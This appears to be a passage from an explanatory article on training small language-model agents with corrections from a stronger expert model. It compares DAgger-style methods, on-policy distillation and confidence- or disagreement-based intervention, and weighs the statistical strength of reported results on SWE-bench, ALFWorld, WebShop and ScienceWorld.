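| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 expert runs and 961 corrected runs | 39.0% |
| 2,000 expert runs and 961 corrected runs | 40.0% |

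The last row and the row with 3,000 expert runs use almost the same amount of data, so comparing them is the fairest test of the corrections. They differ by 4 percentage points, or 20 tasks. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, this difference is about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Lauffer and colleagues also selected the final mixture because it scored highest on this benchmark, which tends to exaggerate its advantage.

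Lauffer and colleagues also compared the model trained with corrections to SWE-smith-LM-32B, which other researchers had trained on 5,016 expert runs. In their tests, SWE-smith-LM-32B scored 36.4% and the model trained with corrections scored 40.0%. However, SWE-smith-LM-32B's own developers had reported 40.2% for it, so the change of test set-up made about as much difference to its score as the corrections appear to have made. Testing both models in the same set-up is the better comparison, but the discrepancy is a reason not to read much into a few points.

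The 7B result looks stronger, with the model trained on corrections scoring 20.8% and the corresponding SWE-smith model 15.2%, a difference of 28 tasks, or about 2.3 standard errors. However, the model with corrections was trained on 8,943 runs and the SWE-smith model on 5,016, and the SWE-smith score came from that model's developers. Lauffer and colleagues' own comparison with cloning found a relative gain of 14% at this size, much less than the 37% implied by the two scores.

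A test of when to switch was inconclusive. Training on runs with early, middle or late switches gave scores of 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that later switches are better, but the early and late scores differ by only eight tasks.

The learner needed the expert's actions in the states it had reached. When it trained instead on its own complete runs that had passed the tests, the 7B model barely improved and the 32B model became much worse.

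### Labelling every turn

Li and colleagues applied DAgger to software repair. As in the original method, a random draw decides whether the expert or the learner acts at each turn, and the expert labels every turn. If a run has 40 turns and the expert takes 60% of them, the expert supplies 40 labels and the scaffold carries out about 24 of them.

The learners were two small models with 4 and 8 billion parameters (4B and 8B), and the expert had 30 billion. There were five rounds of 512 runs each. The expert took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the remaining three, or 72% on average. The proof for DAgger requires the expert's share to shrink towards zero, so its guarantee doesn't apply. When the expert takes 60% of turns, the learner has only a 1% chance of controlling any given five turns in a row, so a long reading loop like the one in the yamllint run would almost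 never occur.

Li and colleagues also tested a version inspired by AggreVaTe, in which the learner controls up to the first 40 turns and the expert finishes. Unlike the original AggreVaTe, this version doesn't estimate how good or bad each action is. The learner also trains on the expert's preferred actions for the turns before the switch, which it doesn't do in on-policy expert corrections.

They compared these methods with three common ways of training language-model agents:

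- **Supervised fine-tuning** is behaviour cloning for language models. Li and colleagues kept only the expert runs that passed the tests.
- **Reinforcement learning on test results** lets the learner attempt each task several times. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.
- **On-policy distillation** has the expert give its probability for each token (a word or part of a word) in the learner's own run.

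In reinforcement learning, a run of dozens of turns gets a single result, which doesn't show which action caused a failure. If every attempt at a task fails, there is no successful run to compare them with. A learner that solves a task 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing eight attempts in a row.

On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token. Its aim is to reduce the average of

log(learner's probability / expert's probability)

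over the tokens that the learner writes. This average is called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it is zero when the two models agree completely. If the learner gives a token a probability of 50% and the expert gives it 5%, the logarithm is 2.3 and training makes the token less likely. The method requires access to the expert's probabilities, which some companies don't provide for their models. Li and colleagues' methods need only the expert's text.

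| Method | Who controls the run | What the learner trains on | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | Learner | One test result per run | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Expert | Expert's actions in successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | Learner | Expert's probabilities for the learner's tokens | 23.4% | 26.2% |
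| AggreVaTe-style | Learner, then expert | Expert's action at every turn | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | Either, chosen at each turn | Expert's action at every turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

### How much better than distillation

These scores cover 466 tasks, because the other 34 would not run on Li and colleagues' system. Leaving out such tasks is common; Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, for example, describes an evaluation with 484. Li and colleagues tested all the methods they trained on the same 466 tasks, so the omission doesn't favour any of them.

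The DAgger-style method beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points with the 4B learner (about 18 tasks) and by 3.6 points with the 8B learner (about 17 tasks). If we treat the runs as independent, these leads are 1.4 and 1.2 standard errors. Luck is a less likely explanation because both learners did better with the DAgger-style method, but neither result is convincing on its own. All the models attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task could be more precise.

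Li and colleagues also held back 100 tasks from SWE-Gym, the collection they used for training. With the DAgger-style method, the 4B learner solved 17 of these tasks and the 8B learner solved 19. With distillation, each solved 16.

The baselines had some disadvantages. The expert's runs passed the tests on only 684 of the 2,338 training tasks, so supervised fine-tuning had 684 runs to learn from. The DAgger-style method collected 2,560 runs and could use those that failed the tests, as long as they ended with a valid patch. The reinforcement learning baseline trained on only 293 tasks.

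The requirement for a valid patch probably hurt distillation too. Before training, the 4B learner submitted a patch in only about half of its benchmark runs. If it did the same on the training tasks, the requirement would have removed about half of distillation's first batch, but far fewer of the runs led by the expert. Li and colleagues call this difficulty a cold start. After about 3,000 training samples, the DAgger-style learner solved 20 of 100 benchmark tasks and the distilled learner solved 13. Letting the expert take some turns may therefore help mainly by producing useful runs early in training.

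They also measured the reverse KL divergence on runs that the learner controlled alone. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With the DAgger-style and AggreVaTe-style methods, it stayed near 0.10. This divergence is more direct evidence of reduced covariate shift than the benchmark scores are, because it measures disagreement with the expert in the states the learner reaches. DAgger's guarantee concerns the same kind of disagreement.

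Supervised fine-tuning, distillation and the DAgger-style method all raised the share of runs with a submission from about half to almost all. Li and colleagues' analysis of the remaining failures is less informative, because the distilled learner failed to submit in only about seven runs (1.5%) and the DAgger-style learner in about ten (2.1%). They asked another language model to classify these runs, and report that 44% of the distilled learner's ended in repetitive loops, compared with 23% of the DAgger-style learner's.

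### When the expert is a model

A model acting as the expert can label every turn of thousands of runs, including the many where the learner was already right. It doesn't tire of questions or lose track of several agents at once. It also avoids the physical problems of takeovers, since the history contains everything the learner has seen. These are large advantages over the students who labelled videos of a robot arm or the people who supervised three robots. Labelling still takes computation, but the expert's time need not limit the number of queries.

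The expert's skill becomes a more important limit, and asking the expert more often doesn't supply skill it lacks. Li and colleagues' expert passed the tests on 29% of the training tasks, so many of its labels came from runs it could not have completed successfully. Lauffer and colleagues' combination of learner and expert solved 62% of one set of training tasks but only 12% of a harder set.

Like people, an expert model may be less reliable in states that the learner created. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) warns that early mistakes can lead to histories where the expert's labels are no longer dependable. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) found that the expert assigned lower and lower probability to the learner's text as a run went on, and that longer training didn't solve this. Its remedy is to mix the two models' turns and gradually give the learner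 more of them. *UOPD* (2026) instead lets the expert take over when it is uncertain about the learner's action.

Even a correct label may not help a weaker learner much, just as the narrow road between cliffs in Ross and Bagnell's example is a good choice only for a driver who can stay on it. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) argues that a disagreement between the expert and the learner doesn't show that following the expert would help, and gives more weight to the expert's guidance where it improves the learner's final result. *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) also checks guidance against what happens later in the run.

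Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent test of the basic idea in *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence*. As in Lauffer and colleagues' method, some of their runs start with the learner and end with the expert. But they store the histories and repeatedly ask the current learner to write the next turn, which the expert scores without anyone running the command. One stored run can therefore support many training updates without the delay of running an agent again.

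They found that the expert was more often unsure about the learner's turns near the point where it had taken over. Their method, CARE-OPD, therefore ignores the updates in each batch on which the expert is least confident. It also trains only on turns that the rest of the run showed to be important, such as a correct diagnosis of the bug. Filtering by confidence is an imperfect safeguard because an expert can be confident and wrong.

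The learner solved 53.2% of SWE-bench Verified before training and the expert 67.2%. Hou and colleagues trained each method three times, so their results show how much scores vary between training runs:

| Method | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.7% | 0.4 |
| On-policy distillation, all turns | 56.3% | 0.6 |
| On-policy distillation, one random turn per run | 57.7% | 0.3 |
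| CARE-OPD | 59.5% | 0.3 |

The methods differ by more than repeated training runs of the same method do, so this is better evidence than a single run of each. However, the standard deviations don't include the uncertainty from testing on a limited set of tasks. CARE-OPD closed 45% of the gap between learner and expert. It also took 45% less time and 44% fewer actions in the environment than distillation on one turn per run.

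Using one random turn per run worked better than using every turn, which resembles STAGGER's strategy of asking for one label and then updating the policy. On a second task, answering questions by searching through documents, the two versions of distillation both scored about 47%, and CARE-OPD scored 49.6%.

In 2026, research with human experts is easier to find in robotics. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, for example, people take over control of a robot hand. Coding agents could learn from people in a similar way, and Lauffer and colleagues suggest extending their method to human experts. But a programmer who took over at turn 29 would first have to read what the agent had done, so labeling random turns would again take a lot of the programmer's time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that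 the field has concentrated on agents that work alone and should study how people steer agents and check their work.

### A benchmark that leading models have outgrown

Current models score far higher than the models in these studies. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, last updated on September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranks first with 97.0%. Qwen 3.8 27B, which is slightly smaller than Lauffer and colleagues' larger learner, scored 86.0%, more than twice that learner's 40.0%. The differences between scaffolds are too small to explain this gap. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum.

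High scores can also have causes other than skill. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reported flawed tests in the benchmark, which OpenAI itself had released, and signs that models had seen the tasks during training. It recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but leading models' scores on that benchmark also rose, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) dates the withdrawal to July 2026 and argues that every published score should come with a record of how people checked the tasks and what they did to prevent leaks.

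These faults matter less for comparing training methods than for measuring absolute skill. Li and colleagues started every method from the same models, so any tasks those models had already seen would have helped every method. But flawed tests can still hide or exaggerate a difference of 18 tasks. Because the starting scores were low, it is also unclear whether corrections would help a learner that already solves most of the benchmark, since the expert may not be able to fix its remaining failures either.

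## Choosing the step at which the stronger model steps in

In the coding experiments, the expert usually acted at randomly chosen steps or on a fixed schedule. Some methods from 2026 instead let the expert judge each action the learner proposes and replace only the doubtful ones. ThriftyDAgger's gate works similarly, but it uses the learner's own estimates of novelty and risk rather than the expert's judgment.

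### Correcting a single action

*UOPD* relies on the expert's confidence in the learner's action. At each turn, the learner writes some reasoning and an action. The expert reads the same history and gives the probability that it would have written each of the learner's L tokens. Its confidence is the average logarithm:

confidence = (1/L) Σ log P(token | history, earlier tokens).

If the expert gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05, its confidence is −1.26.

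A pilot study tested whether low confidence marks a good moment to help. It used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cooling an apple and putting it in a microwave. An untrained learner with 3 billion parameters (3B) first attempted 100 tasks alone, with up to 50 turns each. The researchers then replayed each run up to a chosen turn, let a 7B expert take one action and handed control back to the learner. They chose either a random turn or the first turn on which confidence fell below −1.22, the cutoff for the lowest quarter of all turns. Neither could be the first or last turn of the run. The comparison covers the 93 tasks that had a suitable turn and could be replayed exactly.

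| Expert's one action | Tasks solved | Runs that returned to an earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 (14%) | 87 (94%) |
| At a random turn | 15 (16%) | 85 (91%) |
| At a low-confidence turn | 24 (26%) | 75 (81%) |

The last column roughly measures backtracking, since a learner that returns to an earlier state has often undone its own work. Neither model learned anything between the runs, so the improvement came from the expert's action and what the learner did afterwards.

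The advantage over a random turn is nine tasks, or about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two sets of runs as independent. Timing may explain part of this advantage. If low-confidence turns are scattered evenly, the first comes around turn 4 on average, while a random turn in a 50-turn run comes around turn 25. An early correction leaves the learner more time to benefit. *PIVOT* (2026), which inserts expert text into a learner's answer, found that stepping in later can lower the success rate. On Minesweeper puzzles, the rate was 19% when the expert stepped in after 512 tokens and 12.5% after 2,048.

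### From one correction to a training method

The full method repeats four steps:

1. The learner proposes an action, and the expert scores it.
2. If confidence is below a threshold, the expert writes its own action, and that action goes ahead. Otherwise the learner's does.
3. The learner trains by imitation on the expert's actions and by ordinary on-policy distillation on its own.
4. The expert's target share of turns gradually falls.

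The target share determines the threshold, as in ThriftyDAgger. For the 3B learner on ALFWorld, the target fell from 30% to 5%, and by the end only about 22% of runs contained any correction.

The analysis shows that the expert's actions raise the average reward of a run by

E[Σ (Q(expert's action) − Q(learner's action))],

where the sum covers the turns on which the expert steps in, and the Q-values assume that the learner acts afterwards. If each replacement adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success and there are two per run, success rises by 10 points. The formula holds for any rule, including a random one, so it doesn't show that low confidence finds the right turns. It also gives a positive gain only if the expert's replacements help on average. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) drops this assumption and gives negative weight to expert actions that lower the learner's expected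 reward.

Imitation is also useful because on-policy distillation can make the learner fail more often, even when the expert succeeds more often than the learner. Suppose actions A and B succeed, C fails, and the learner picks each a third of the time. The expert picks A 79.2% of the time, B 0.8% and C 20%. On-policy distillation strongly penalises B because the expert rarely picks it, so a small first update moves some of B's probability to A and some to C, which increases the learner's failure rate. Imitating the expert instead lowers the probability of both B and C.

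The main tests compared this method with plain on-policy distillation on new ALFWorld tasks and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the learner has to buy a product that fits a description.

| Task and learner | On-policy distillation | UOPD |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 3B | 85.3% | 88.8% |
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| WebShop, 3B | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 52.3% | 58.6% |

The gains are small for test sets of 134 and 128 tasks. Each figure averages three test runs of a trained model, so it doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs. In a larger test of 22,523 questions that require several searches, the method raised accuracy by 2.7 to 8.0 percentage points on each of four datasets and reduced the average number of turns from 5.2 to 3.9.

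When the expert stepped in at random turns at the same target rate, the 3B learner solved 83.8% of the ALFWorld tasks and 64.6% of the WebShop tasks, slightly less than with no intervention. This is stronger evidence for the confidence signal than the pilot provides, because the random corrections weren't limited to one per run. Removing imitation also lowered success on ALFWorld, to 80.8%, even though the expert still stepped in.

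### Letting the chance of intervention rise with disagreement

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, object that a hard threshold can turn a small error in the score into a complete change of control. They make the decision random instead. For each token the learner proposes, let r be the expert's probability divided by the learner's. The score s is the average of

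r − 1 − log r,

and the expert takes the turn with probability s/(1 + s).

If the two models agree on every token, r is 1 and the expert never steps in. If the learner gives every token a probability of 50% and the expert gives it 5%, s is 1.40 and the expert steps in 58% of the time. As the learner improves, the score falls, so the expert steps in less often without a preset schedule.

This score measures disagreement between the two models, whereas confidence depends only on the expert. Suppose five next words are equally good and both models give each a probability of 20%. The expert's confidence is low whichever word the learner writes, but the disagreement is zero. Summed action entropy had a similar weakness in the jail cell. The difference may be small in practice, since *UOPD* also tested a disagreement signal and got nearly the same success rates.

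### Training on words the learner did not write

On-policy distillation reduces the reverse KL divergence, which is an average over the learner's own tokens. When the expert takes a turn, its tokens enter the training data, so the average is no longer the reverse KL divergence.

Suppose the learner chooses between two tokens with equal probability, while the expert picks the first 90% of the time. The logarithm of the learner's probability divided by the expert's is −0.59 for the first token and 1.61 for the second. Its average is 0.51 over the learner's choices, which is the correct reverse KL divergence, but −0.37 over the expert's choices. A divergence cannot be negative, and minimising this second average would push the models apart, because it becomes more negative the more they differ.

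UOPD avoids the problem by switching to imitation on those turns. Liu and colleagues keep the original objective and multiply each expert token's term by

learner's probability / expert's probability.

In the example, the weights are 0.56 for the first token and 5 for the second, and the weighted average is 0.51 again. The correction applies only within a given context and doesn't undo the effect of the expert's actions on which states the run reaches. Liu and colleagues also cap the weights to keep training stable, which can bring back some of the bias. If the expert gives a token 80% probability and the learner gives it 1%, the weight is about 0.01, so the learner learns little directly from an action it would hardly ever have tried.

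The experiments still favour the weights. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple experiments, a 1.7B learner with a 4B expert had these success rates:

| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 17.1% |
| Best earlier method | 22.2% |
| Random intervention based on disagreement, with weights | 27.5% |
| Same, without weights | 21.5% |
| Same, with imitation-style training | 23.1% |
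| Same, with the best of three fixed thresholds | 23.2% |

The expert scored 26.1%. When Liu and colleagues gave every method the same number of interventions, their method scored 24.2% and the next best scored 18.7%, so extra help doesn't explain the lead. Imitation-style training lowered the learner's score on an instruction-following test from 71.3 to 65.7, while the weighted version raised it to 74.3. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with UOPD.

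### Whose history and whose half-written action

When the expert intervenes, it writes the current action, and that action then becomes part of the history. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) separates these two effects. When a language model learns to predict a token, the context contains the earlier turns and the part of the current action already written. The learner or the expert could have produced either of these. Training can therefore be on-policy in the history, in the tokens of the current action, or in both.

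DAgger combines the learner's history with the expert's action. In standard on-policy distillation, both come from the learner. Gao and colleagues tested all four combinations of learner or expert history with learner or expert action, using three models on four tasks. The expert was a frozen copy of the learner that also received written advice on how to solve the task, and it supplied the target probabilities in every combination. The table shows success rates for the 8B model. ToolQA tests question answering from databases and documents, and OfficeBench tests office work such as email and spreadsheets.

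| History | Current action | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 81.7% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| Learner | Expert | 81.1% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Expert | Learner | 79.8% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| Learner | Learner | 74.5% | 65.9% | 60.8% | 58.9% |

Pairing the learner's history with the expert's action worked best in 10 of the 12 cases. The exceptions were two models on ToolQA, where having the expert write everything scored 0.6 points higher. Having the learner write everything was worst in all 12 cases.

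The learner's histories gave the expert more to correct, as 83% to 85% of those sampled contained an unresolved mistake, compared with 14% to 19% of the expert's own. But the expert corrected mistakes less well when it had to continue from the learner's words. 80% of its actions were appropriate when it wrote the whole action, compared with 56% when it had to keep the learner's reasoning and half of the learner's command.

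Runs written entirely by the learner still helped when mixed with others. With the 14B model, an equal mix of all four combinations beat the best single combination by 0.5 to 3.3 points, and saving most of the learner-written examples for later rounds improved the final result further. The expert in these tests shared the learner's weights, so its actions were probably easy to imitate. A larger or differently trained expert might write actions that are harder for the learner to copy.

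### Delays that look reasonable

*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (Zhao and Yu, 2026) questions whether the expert's token probabilities identify the steps that matter. Zhao and Yu selected the turns where the expert and learner disagreed most and let the expert finish the task from there. On ScienceWorld, the expert succeeded 27.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for the learner, so it could still handle the states the learner had created.

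The expert's scores were less useful than its actions. Looking in one more drawer seems reasonable on its own, so the expert gives it a fair probability, even if the learner keeps searching until it runs out of turns. When given one of its own successful continuations to read, the expert lowered the probability of hedging and searching words two to three times as much as it did for other words. A gate based on scores computed without that continuation would presumably let many of these delays pass.

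Zhao and Yu therefore retrained the expert to give the better-informed scores without seeing the continuation. This raised a 4B learner's success rate on ALFWorld from 65.8% to 81.9%. They did not test the retrained expert as a gate. Their results also cast doubt on how well intervention methods carry over to new settings. The method from *Look Ahead Before You Distill* beat plain distillation in only 5 of Zhao and Yu's 12 comparisons, although it had been ahead on every task in Liu and colleagues' tests.

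In tasks with a single written answer, there may be no decisive step. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that accuracy rose by about 0.1 percentage points for each expert correction, and that the gains were spread across the whole answer. Choosing the step may matter more when an action changes what the learner sees next.

### Whether the learner can decide alone

UOPD and Liu and colleagues' method reduce how often the expert acts, but the expert must still read every step and score each proposal, and also write an action whenever it steps in. Training with UOPD took 11.5% longer than plain distillation on ALFWorld and 14.7% longer on WebShop. Both methods also need the expert's token probabilities, as on-policy distillation generally does. A person in the expert's place would have to watch the whole run, as in HG-DAgger.

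To save the expert's computation, the learner has to choose before the expert reads anything. *Spend Teacher Tokens Where They Matter* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics problems, but the learner chooses whole attempts instead of steps. The learner tries each problem four times and keeps only problems with both right and wrong answers. It compares its internal activations during each wrong attempt with those during a right one. It then gives the expert one wrong attempt per problem, favouring attempts whose activations differ from those of the right one for longest relative to the attempt's length. Across three pairs of models, the expert read 3.5% to 5.0% as much text as in plain distillation, and average accuracy stayed within 0.1 points. A method that picked out 5% of the tokens after the expert had read everything saved almost none of the expert's computation.

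*OmniOPD* (2026) comes closer to choosing steps. The learner selects the points in its reasoning where its next-token entropy is highest, and the expert checks a short passage at each. Selecting these points doesn't require the expert, but the method misses mistakes that the learner makes with confidence.

Other learners decide when to ask for help while they work. *R2V Agent* (2026) uses a separate gate that combines the small model's uncertainty with a verifier's signals and features of the run. In *Sibyl*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead make asking the expert one of the learner's own actions. To teach it when to ask, they first have the expert propose an action at every step of the learner's failed runs. Where the expert's action differs from the learner's, they replay the run with that one action changed, and they train the learner to ask at the steps where the change turns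 failure into success. Reinforcement learning then refines when the learner asks by comparing runs that asked with runs that didn't from the same state. The trained learner decides alone when to ask, and it also learns from the answers so that it needs to ask less often.

On ALFWorld, a 0.6B learner solved 95.2% of tasks with 0.8 requests per task, while the expert alone solved 82.4%. The benefit of asking was less clear on WebShop. The 0.6B learner asked at 65% of steps and solved 80.4% of tasks, but a learner trained on expert demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning solved 80.6% without asking. A 1.7B learner asked at only 3% of steps and solved 84.6%.

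Checking every step of the failed ALFWorld runs cost less than $2 in expert-model fees. The later reinforcement learning, in which the learner chose when to ask, cost $93. Fang and colleagues estimate that after about 1,800 tasks, the savings over using the expert for everything would cover the total of $105, not counting the learner's own training computation.
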